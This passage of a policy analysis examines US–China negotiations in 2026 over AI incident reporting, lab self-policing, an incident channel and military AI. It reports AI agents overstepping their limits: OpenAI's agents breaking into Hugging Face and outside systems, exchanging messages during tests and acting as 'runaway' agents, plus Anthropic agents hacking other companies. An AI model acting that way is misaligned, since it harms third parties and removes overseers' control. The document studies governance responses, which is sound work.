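So far, self-policing has worked better on hostile customers than on the labs' own mistakes. Anthropic found the 2025 espionage campaign itself and published a detailed account. But outsiders were the first to make OpenAI's two big incidents of 2026 public. Hugging Face announced the break-in before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, and outside researchers uncovered the activity on the German wiki.

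OpenAI also had internal warnings, which its executives brushed aside months before its models began hacking outside systems, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the accord. According to Duball's summary of that report, which drew on company emails, executives pushed for faster model testing, and it went ahead without suitable security checks. The people who could have prevented the break-in apparently knew enough to worry but lacked the authority to slow the testing.

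This pattern fits the companies' incentives, since catching foreign spies makes a lab look vigilant, while losing control of its own agents makes it look careless. This complicates the American proposal, because labs have the least reason to report accidents, which are the incidents Washington and Beijing could most easily discuss. The comparison is only weak evidence, though, because it rests on very few cases and nobody can count the incidents that labs never noticed or never mentioned. Anthropic has also reported accidents of its own, in which agents hacked into other companies' systems.

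Supporters of self-policing can answer that labs would not have to judge themselves. The September accord calls for independent auditors, and an auditor who examined internal tests as well as finished models might have asked why OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages in May. SB 53 also bars companies from retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers. Independent audits and protection for staff would both help in the United States. But a Chinese audit would reassure Washington only if Americans trusted the auditor, and China's leading testing institutions all depend to some degree on the state.

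### Whether promises work without penalties

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. The public seems to share some of these doubts. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the accord, 73% of Americans said they worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

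The usual reply is that companies already face consequences. OpenAI is defending a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy doesn't excuse the company. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The June order also directs prosecutors to prioritize cases in which someone uses AI to break into computers. But the main federal hacking law punishes intentional access, so it applies much more clearly to a criminal using an AI agent than to a lab whose agents acted on their own. Lawsuits take years, and a Chinese victim would struggle to bring one in California.

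A better reply is that penalties can discourage honesty. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional errors to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, and the system has collected a vast number of reports. Labs might admit more near misses on similar terms. But pilots value this protection because a regulator could otherwise suspend their licences. The June order expressly avoids creating a similar threat for AI labs, so the government would have nothing to offer them in exchange for admitting near misses.

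### Unequal control over the companies

A voluntary promise also means different things in the two countries. An American lab can refuse a government request and challenge it in court. A Chinese lab is much less able to refuse, and might need official approval before admitting an incident to foreigners. American critics could reasonably say that Washington would be asking its companies to be candid with Chinese rivals when Beijing decides how much those rivals can disclose.

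State control could make the proposal work better, though, if Beijing wanted it to. The Cyberspace Administration could add tests for hacking ability to its registration process, and every Chinese company with a public chatbot would have to comply. But a lab might not report an incident that embarrassed the Chinese government or involved its intelligence services, and American labs would have no way to tell whether a silent lab had nothing to report or had been ordered to keep quiet.

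## How each side received the proposals before the talks

No Chinese ministry publicly responded to the two American proposals before the talks opened in New York on 20 September. Beijing's view has to be inferred from what officials stressed in private, warnings from the cyberspace regulator and the security minister, and complaints in state media. Americans said more in public, but they mostly argued about whether to slow AI development, which neither proposal would have done.

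### Indirect evidence from China

Chinese officials clearly wanted the talks. Three people told Chen that these officials saw them as a major result of the leaders' summit and had repeatedly stressed their importance in preparatory meetings. That claim has better support than anything Chen reported about the proposals, but it does not show that Beijing welcomed what the United States planned to raise. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (3 September 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University regretted that Beijing had set out no clear public agenda of its own, leaving the United States to shape many of the topics.

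The closest thing to a list of Chinese terms came from Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV that often signals official thinking. It set two conditions in a post on 30 August, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The two countries would have to jointly distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and Washington would have to prove that its own companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" discussion. Yuyuantantian also accused Anthropic's Claude of covertly monitoring users, and described American talk of "control" as an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies.

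The post appeared five days before the Reuters story and criticized a different idea. In a passage quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the writer objected to Americans discussing how to get China to restrict "AI models with dangerous capabilities". Still, the post's second condition is directly relevant to self-policing. A lab that polices itself does not have to submit to an outside audit, so a Chinese negotiator who took the post seriously would have thought the American proposal too lenient towards American labs. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment similarly told Chen that the Chinese side was concerned about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough.

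In the same week, China's cyberspace regulator warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks". Chinese regulators' concern about this predates OpenAI's runaway agents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces it to a safety framework of September 2024, whose drafters thought a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. In May 2026 the regulator also issued joint guidelines on AI agents, telling developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Chinese labs therefore already had official instructions to do part of what "police themselves" might mean.

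The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was more worried about American models. In an essay of 13 September, he named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure. He listed six main dangers from AI, including a threat to the political regime, as Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. He also wanted China to build a comprehensive risk-control system quickly, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Some Californian programmers had recently announced that they had used AI to help write a worm (a program that spreads by itself) able to break into millions of accounts on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*. All this suggests that Beijing took AI-directed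 attacks seriously, but not that it wanted to monitor them jointly with Washington, whose intelligence services were among the attackers it feared.

Chinese scholars were more forthcoming than officials. Xiao proposed that the relevant agencies name emergency contact points for AI incidents, which could later become a crisis mechanism. She also wanted the two governments to notify each other of AI vulnerabilities, identify infrastructure to protect, and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. She had warned in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a Tsinghua report from June, that governments might increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University called in May for reciprocal exchanges on incident reporting and red-teaming, according to the newsletter AI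 Safety in China.

These ideas are closer to the monitoring proposal than to self-policing, because they rely on governments to warn each other. A negative list could go further than anything Chen's source described if it applied to the two governments' own hackers as well as criminals. It would be harder for the governments to notify each other of vulnerabilities, because Beijing would have to make an exception to its ban on sending undisclosed flaws abroad.

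### The demand to reopen export controls

Nikkei's sources reported one concrete Chinese demand, that the leaders revisit American export controls on advanced chips at their meeting. Washington was never likely to trade looser chip controls directly for cooperation on cyberattacks. It would give up little by sharing warnings about attacks, which might help both countries, but advanced chips would strengthen every part of China's AI industry, including its military uses.

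It is also unclear how much Beijing would have given up for chips. Khalid points out that in December 2025 the administration cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in return for 25% of the proceeds, and that Beijing then told customs agents to block the chips and domestic firms to pause their orders. Khalid concludes that China will not trade away its technological self-sufficiency. But the H200 was not Nvidia's best chip, and a government might turn away older chips to protect its own chipmakers while still wanting the newest ones or the machines that make them.

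Da Wei, who directs Xiao's centre at Tsinghua, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that China's leaders have come to see their country as America's equal and are less afraid that US containment will hold it back. TNW infers from this that China has little reason to use its leverage on a monitoring agreement "it never asked for". That is plausible, although a confident government might also find it easier to accept an arrangement that requires few concessions and protects its own networks.

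Xiao asked that neither government impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, a much smaller request than concessions on chips. Washington could have agreed to this without changing any existing control. But over the summer Bessent, who was due to lead the talks, had floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies.

### The Carolina Principles

Two days before the Reuters story, G20 ministers at a US-hosted meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, adopted a short statement on how governments should treat new technologies. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of a "historic moment of unity", according to the Commerce Department's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026).

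The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) is milder than Reuters' description of it as an attempt to discourage AI-specific regulation. It never mentions AI by name, and most of it is about research funding, test sites and public procurement. On regulation, governments agree to apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and to consider what people lose when adoption is delayed. Kratsios had planned to ask countries to "reserve new regulation for novel considerations", according to a Reuters story carried by GDN Online, but the ministers settled on the weaker "focus" instead of "reserve". Each country may apply the principles flexibly and keeps control of its own policy. According to Forkast, the principles are not binding, and G20 leaders were due to review them in December.

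China therefore gave up little by signing. Domino Theory describes Chinese AI regulation as a patchwork of rules aimed at specific harms, which is close to what the principles recommend. Beijing could defend even its rules on generative AI as an answer to novel problems. At the same meeting, Vice Commerce Minister Jiang Chenghua still called for a fair global governance system for AI and for the United Nations to be the main channel for setting standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026).

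TNW found it awkward that Washington was asking the G20 to write no AI rules while seeking a monitoring arrangement with Beijing, but conceded that a voluntary channel between two governments is not a set of rules. The principles also encourage voluntary international cooperation and the sharing of best practice, which describes the reported proposals quite well. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thought the clause on novel considerations left room for new measures against loss of control.

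The tension was greater in how Washington presented the risk. Kratsios's prepared remarks warned policymakers against treating every emerging technology as "a first-of-a-kind policy problem". The same week, by Chen's account, Washington wanted to discuss attacks by AI systems with China as a danger serious enough for two rivals to cooperate on. The Chapel Hill meeting would have done little to reassure Chinese officials who already thought American labs were under-regulated.

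Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested an AI body modelled on FINRA, according to Forkast. FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of a federal agency. An AI version would combine self-policing with penalties, so it might have done more than the reported offer to Beijing, which had no penalties.

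### Reactions in Washington and from the labs

On 8 September Bessent rejected a pause in AI development "because the Chinese won't pause". A week later, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), he said that labs should be accountable for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important. Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown on 14 September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". These statements left American negotiators little room to trade restraint by American labs for restraint by Chinese ones, though they did not rule out sharing information about incidents.

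In Congress, House Speaker Mike Johnson came close to supporting the approach Chen's source had described, though he was responding to calls for a moratorium, not to the proposals. On 13 September he urged Congress not to impose an emergency halt (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two days later he said that AI companies "can self-regulate", and that Trump and Xi needed to "keep tabs and make commitments to one another". He rejected a transnational regulator, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Other lawmakers disagreed with him about self-regulation. Some called for new rules after two Anthropic researchers warned that AI could lead to human extinction, and some wanted hearings on the Hugging Face break-in.

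People at the leading labs asked for more than self-policing. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter urging the US government to support international efforts to pace automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. Anthropic wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing development. The American proposals, as Chen described them, included no way to verify what a lab had done.

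On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing frontier AI development, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed. Amodei also asked Washington to tighten chip controls and crack down on distillation. He wrote that these steps could "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years (quoted in Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). He acknowledged that pacing AI development globally would require China's cooperation.

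Beijing responded publicly to the essay, which it had not done for the two proposals. On 14 September Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance. The ministry also called on all parties to work together, as Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. The state-backed *Global Times* was harsher and called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026). Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Qi that no company would really slow down because each wanted the others to slow while it kept running, which is almost exactly what Bessent had said about China.

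Amodei's two aims are compatible in principle, since a country can negotiate while it holds a lead. But the essay gave Chinese officials another reason to suspect that a safety request from American labs was also an attempt to hold China back. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Nikkei that the leading American labs took a harder line on China than the rest of their industry, which made it difficult for Washington to bring a single position to the talks.

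### The case for a modest first step

Triolo nevertheless thought the timing was critical and told Reuters it was "now or never". Samm Sacks, who wanted a channel for sharing observations, expected limited results but warned that unmonitored agents could do massive damage in either country. Singer thought both governments had a motive to manage a crisis that crossed their borders. On this view, even modest proposals could be worthwhile because there was no official channel for AI incidents.

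Thorbecke (2026) argued in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that if each side knew what the other feared and was doing about it, neither could so easily use suspicion as an excuse for recklessness. She quoted Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who warned that without this knowledge, leaders would assume their rivals were sacrificing safety to win the race.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected less. He told Nikkei that his expectations were "very low", given how many grievances Washington wanted to air. A channel would also be useful only if participants were willing to share information through it. Of ten leading Chinese developers, only five had published safety test results alongside any release in the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI cited by Thorbecke. Labs that do not publish routine tests are unlikely to volunteer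 embarrassing accidents, but that is a reason to ask for more information. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, who was also doubtful about the wider relationship, saw some room for exchanging information on incidents.

### The case for asking for more

The Center for American Progress called self-policing insufficient, given how serious the rogue-agent incidents were and how quickly AI was advancing. It wanted the two governments to discuss slowing the frontier, and proposed that they work towards five results:

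1. an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
2. a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", the phrase from the Yuyuantantian post, that would justify slowing development;
3. a working group on testing and restrictions, with a date for its next meeting;
4. a joint declaration that both countries should publish research on aligning and controlling AI;
5. a statement by Trump and Xi on the risk of losing control.

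The center argued that self-interest would be enough to start on this, even without trust, because the Communist Party cares above all about staying in power and an American model that escaped and caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The center also suggested opening the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and letting the Chinese delegation ask questions. The briefing would have had little downside, since OpenAI and METR had already published accounts of the attack, and it would have tested whether the delegation included anyone able to ask good questions.

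The plan was weakest on the second result. The center admitted that either side could always find a way to reject a definition, and Beijing could plausibly classify almost any American complaint as "technological competition". The center was also too generous in judging that the United States had mostly met the post's demand for equal rules. It cited state investigations of OpenAI, temporary restrictions on Anthropic's models and an Illinois law requiring independent audits. But those audits do not begin until January 2028, and the federal testing framework was still secret.

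Bessent's refusal to pause was a more immediate obstacle. He had blamed China for it, so the center hoped he might reconsider if China cooperated. This was optimistic, because six days later Trump gave a different reason for refusing, which was to keep America's lead. The red phone and the working group could still have gone ahead without any agreement to slow down.

### Whether grievances would spoil the talks

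Khalid thought monitoring and self-policing addressed a problem that both governments had. He argued that the complaint about distillation was different, and that if it set the tone for the talks, the United States would achieve none of its aims. He thought Washington wanted to use the accusation as leverage on market access, procurement and data, and that this would fail because China would not trade away its drive for self-sufficiency. He also wrote that it was unrealistic to ask China to forgo hacking capabilities that the United States was preparing to use itself.

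He addressed the obvious objection, the Chinese-linked espionage campaign of 2025. He agreed that it belonged on the agenda but said that screening customers by nationality would not have stopped it. He thought rules on what AI providers must detect, log and report might have, if both countries had written them. Such rules would demand more than the American proposal, which asked labs to act voluntarily.

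Washington could reply that distillation is also a safety problem, because a rival may copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. A US negotiator who ignored distillation would also have trouble defending the talks at home, where Congress and the leading labs were pressing the issue. The safety argument would have been more persuasive if the administration had published evidence against Moonshot AI. As it was, China could answer with grievances of its own. Beijing had its complaint about chips, and in the summer People's Daily Online had accused American companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry despite the presidents' agreement to talk. The Center for American Progress considered distillation and chips legitimate subjects but wanted the delegations not to spend all their time on them. Limiting that time would not be easy for officials who were also negotiating trade.

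### Whether Beijing would keep its word

The most sceptical Americans doubted that any promise from Beijing about cyberattacks had value. China Books Review's *Before parity*, written in 2026 ahead of a Trump-Xi summit, cites China's record of espionage and of planting cyberweapons in other countries' networks for later use. It compares China to the Soviet Union in the nuclear age, and concludes that credible talks on control must wait until Beijing has capabilities comparable to America's, because a government that is behind has every reason to sign an agreement, catch up and then ignore it.

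By that standard, the wait might have been short, since analysts at JPMorgan, whom Qi quotes, placed Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 "close to the US capability frontier". The essay also favours some agreement before parity. It recommends that Washington reaffirm red lines against attacks on civilian infrastructure and promise to respect them itself.

Chinese officials also distrusted the United States, fearing that it would use Mythos against China, according to Bloomberg. Xiao recounts that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally. A Chinese official could therefore have asked whether American labs would keep their word, especially as OpenAI had taken weeks to admit what its agents did on the German wiki.

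Doubts about compliance are a bigger problem for self-policing than for monitoring, because breaches would be harder to detect. If Beijing withheld a warning about an attack, the victim might still find the intruder and trace it to China. But US officials would be unlikely to find out if a Chinese lab quietly stopped testing its models for hacking ability.

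## From the New York talks to the Shenzhen meeting, September to December 2026

On Sunday 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He wanted a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

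Bessent's plan required less of governments than the monitoring idea in Chen's story, because they would not have to look for attacks. They would pass on only what they already knew and judged to be grave. But the plan also covered more than hacking, since an AI system could cause a national emergency in other ways, such as by malfunctioning and shutting down a power grid.

### AI at the trade table

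Trade Representative Jamieson Greer joined Bessent on the American side. He Lifeng led the Chinese side, as Chen's second source had thought likely, and brought the trade negotiator Li Chenggang. They met at the headquarters of JPMorgan, which lent the rooms because security for the United Nations General Assembly was about to close much of midtown, but took no part in the talks. Working-level teams continued into Monday. The four negotiators Stanciuc and Xinhua name all work on trade or finance. Neither mentions Kratsios or China's science minister, who Chen's second source had thought might attend.

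The meeting covered tariffs as well as AI. Greer announced that the Board of Trade, a body for negotiating tariff cuts on goods that neither side considers strategic, was now operating. The tariff truce and China's suspension of its export controls on rare earths were both due to end on 10 November.

The clear advantage of this arrangement was that the negotiators already knew each other and could get an answer from their presidents. But either government could use a promise to send warnings as leverage in an argument about soybeans. Greer ruled out the most tempting trade by excluding export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing most wanted to reopen. MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended the same exclusion in the spring. Still, Greer could only decide what the Americans would discuss, and Chinese officials could go slowly on AI if they were unhappy about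 chips.

Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026), and told reporters that moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. The Chinese readout carried by Xinhua dealt almost entirely with trade. It ended with one sentence noting that the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues", and did not mention an American proposal. The two sides agreed to meet again about AI but set no date, place or format.

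Stanciuc's article does not report that Bessent raised self-policing, and it is not a second source for Chen's story. It mentions an American plan to ask labs in both countries to share threat information, and credits Nikkei with the news. That credit appears to be a mistake, because TNW's earlier article on the Nikkei report got that information from Reuters.

Beijing accepted the notification idea within a week, although the two governments had needed four months to arrange a first conversation. Chinese officials may already have heard a version of it, since Craig Mundie had been sounding them out on American ideas for weeks. They may also have thought it would require little of them. The wording the two governments eventually agreed on does not oblige either to send any particular warning.

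### The two summit texts

The summit nearly ended without any public result on AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported on 25 September that the presidents had finished their meetings without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. Late that night the White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). On Saturday China's state news agency published the Chinese version in English as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), a list in which AI is the seventh point.

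| | White House fact sheet | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
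| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The difference in names is the most visible and probably the least important. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". The Chinese government's text does not mention this agreement in English or in the original Chinese, which uses the ordinary term for artificial intelligence throughout.

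The new name could cause confusion over when to send an urgent warning. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at nearly everything. An official who read "SI incident" in that sense would not count the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents responsible could not even work out how their own test was scored. The White House evidently means AI in general, but an agreement on urgent warnings would be clearer with a term that both sides use and understand in the same way.

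The two texts also differ slightly on the date. "By November" would have allowed a meeting in October, which a Treasury spokesperson had mentioned as a possibility on 4 September, while "in November" fixed the month. The difference may just be loose drafting. Both texts call the November meeting the "next" exchange, which implies that one had already taken place. Chinese state radio, in *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026), described the conversation before the summit, held in New York, as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism.

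Neither of the proposals that Chen reported is in the agreement. The complete Chinese text does not mention monitoring, cyberattacks or AI companies. Neither does the White House's three-sentence passage on the dialogue and the channel, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes. By contrast, the sixth Chinese point, on drugs, records that police from the two countries "jointly cracked multiple cases" and caught dozens of suspects. Governments usually publicize their joint investigations, but on AI the two countries promised only to exchange views and set up a line of communication.

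Foreign Minister Wang Yi went a little further when he summed up the visit for Chinese media, saying the two presidents had agreed to make good use of their AI dialogue mechanisms and to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Of the Chinese statements after the summit, this comes closest to cooperation against AI-directed attacks, and it resembles Bessent's aim in May of keeping powerful models away from criminals. But Wang may have had American agencies in mind as much as criminals, since Chinese officials had spent the summer worrying about what those agencies might do with Mythos.

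The Chinese list also includes, unnumbered, an agreement between the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This is separate from the AI channel, but the two could overlap. If a runaway agent got into a military network, officials would have to decide which line to use without guidance from the published sentences. Karson and Koh would choose the civilian one.

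Early verdicts on the summit were lukewarm. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a Manila Times report, called the summit "short on breakthroughs". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more positive. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), he argued that the emphasis on working-level contacts, military dialogue and crisis management was meant to make stability less dependent on the two leaders' personal relationship. That is a fair reading of the intention, but success depends on officials below the presidents having work to do, which the texts leave for later.

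### How far each president would go

Trump agreed to the channel, but said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a later Reuters story published in The Straits Times as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Kratsios was blunter in a post on X, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejecting any "globalist scheme of control", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

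These statements are consistent with the channel, because a line for sending messages does not restrict what OpenAI may build. The difficulty would come when the two governments decide which incidents to report, because they would also have to decide what labs should look for, record and tell officials. An American negotiator who took Kratsios's warning seriously might see that as the start of the drift.

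Xi said publicly that AI must develop under human control, but in Washington he did not explain what that would require of a company or a government. Diao Daming of Renmin University was somewhat more specific, arguing on state radio that the two countries had the ability and the duty to manage the pace and direction of AI development. Trump and Bessent had both rejected a slowdown days earlier, so the Americans would not discuss managing the pace.

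### The comparison with nuclear hotlines

Journalists soon compared the incident channel to the Washington–Moscow hotline. The comparison appeared in the headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, and Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people had likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone".

The Washington-Moscow line opened in August 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which urgent letters between the two leaders took many hours to send, decode and translate. The first version used teleprinters, and the line was never a telephone. Each side wrote in its own language and the recipient translated, so nobody had to rely on live interpretation, and both leaders had time to think before they replied. Operators at each end exchanged test messages around the clock so that they would notice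 any fault before a crisis.

The most relevant use of the Washington-Moscow hotline came in June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the Six-Day War. The US Navy sent aircraft towards the ship, and Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow where they were going and why, since Soviet commanders could see them on radar but could not tell their purpose. Washington could explain a runaway American AI agent to Beijing in the same way.

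But a line does not settle when either side has to use it. The United States and the Soviet Union made a separate agreement in 1971 that listed events requiring an immediate message. These included an unexplained incident involving the possible detonation of a nuclear weapon, and signs of interference with missile warning systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed on the equivalent of the 1963 line, but they did not publish an equivalent of the 1971 list. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) summarises an article by Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could still mistake a technical event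 for an attack.

A message also has to reach the person who needs it. In January 1995 Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket that Russian radar crews took for a possible American missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the crews. The same failure could easily happen in either country here. A warning about a runaway agent might reach the Chinese foreign ministry overnight, while the engineers at the affected company who could block the agent heard nothing until morning.

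The comparison is weakest on what each government knows. A nuclear power's armed forces control and track its weapons, while no government knows nearly as much about what AI agents are doing inside private companies. The companies themselves can be slow to notice, as OpenAI was with Hugging Face.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan at a dinner in New York for the 60th anniversary of the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private organisation that promotes contact between the two countries. According to The Straits Times, he presented the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the Shenzhen meeting the following week to advance the dialogue.

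He also said the two sides would alert each other to serious incidents through the direct channel. As a new step, he expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" of the technology. He added that "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

The exchange on testing was the item on the official American agenda closest to self-policing, because testing before release is a large part of what a careful lab does. It also revived the "best practices" that Bessent had promised in May. However, he was talking about what governments would tell each other, and the reported remarks include no request to labs in either country.

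Singer had advised starting with testing methods, which are probably the easiest subject for technical staff to discuss without giving much away. Specialists could compare how they set up a practice network, stop an agent from reaching the internet during a test, or tell whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. They would soon reach the limits of what their governments allow, though, because the American threshold for a dangerous hacking model was secret. Chinese experts might have no such threshold to share, since China's compulsory tests were mostly about content.

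It is unclear how much of this agenda China had accepted. EconoTimes points out that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list model testing or human authority over decisions. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) described the alert channel and the exchange of testing standards as Bessent's hopes, and put "super intelligence" in quotation marks. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. According to the broadcaster, he called in general terms for cooperation on trade, technology and culture and for careful handling of differences.

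According to EconoTimes, Bessent described an arrangement in which each government would notify the other of a serious incident involving *its own* models. This is sensible for accidents, since the country whose lab lost control of an agent usually has the records, but it works badly for deliberate attacks. Read literally, the rule would have required Washington to warn Beijing about the 2025 espionage campaign, which used a US model and which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It would also make China responsible for warning of attacks that use downloaded Chinese models, even though Beijing would rarely see those attacks.

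### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. In September, Xiao Qian had asked both governments to avoid this kind of step just before a dialogue. The meeting went ahead anyway, which suggests that Beijing wanted either the meeting itself or the trade results enough to tolerate the new restrictions. The leaders also discussed tariff reductions of about $60 billion and agreed to maintain their trade truce, which now ran until January.

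BigGo Finance reports that Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The claim is uncertain because BigGo compiles other outlets' news and does not explain what the guardrails are, who would apply them or which leader used the phrase. It also reports that Trump said he and Xi shared a strong interest in superintelligence, but that he did not define the term.

The report is also hard to reconcile with what Trump said on the same day. He opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address its security risks together and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Both accounts can be right, because Trump objected to worldwide regulation, and a few understandings between two presidents would not amount to that. But in September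 Trump had resisted limits on what American labs may do, and he gave no sign of accepting them in November, so reading "guardrails" to mean such limits would go beyond the report.

Bessent reported the only specific result. On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, as quoted in The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). He counted this agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. It may be what "minimum guardrails" referred to, although neither report connects the two.

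If Bessent described it accurately, the understanding is much broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in Lima in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. His description is arguably too broad to be true. The Phalanx gun on American warships can fire at an incoming missile without a sailor's order, because a sailor would be too slow. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person must approve every shot. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the agreement as covering *major* military decisions, which both armed forces could more easily accept. The same article noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

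The presidents' understanding would also do little about AI-directed cyberattacks. A military hacking unit could leave as much of the work to an AI model as the hackers of 2025 did and still truthfully report that humans were involved in its decisions. The understanding would prohibit an attack that nobody ordered, but it would not stop an agent that has escaped its developer from carrying one out.

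### Whether the channel works

On 17 November, nearly eight weeks after the summit, EconoTimes found that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. A week earlier, Bessent had said the countries were still establishing a channel. Karson and Koh's proposal remained the most detailed public design, but neither government had publicly adopted it.

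This is slow, though not unusually so. The cyber hotline that Obama and Xi promised in 2015 took more than fourteen months to open. The governments may also have settled some of these points in private. They would have a decent reason to keep a threshold secret, since hostile states could use a published one to work out how much they could do without setting off an alert. But companies cannot report the right incidents to their government if they do not know which incidents it has promised to pass on.

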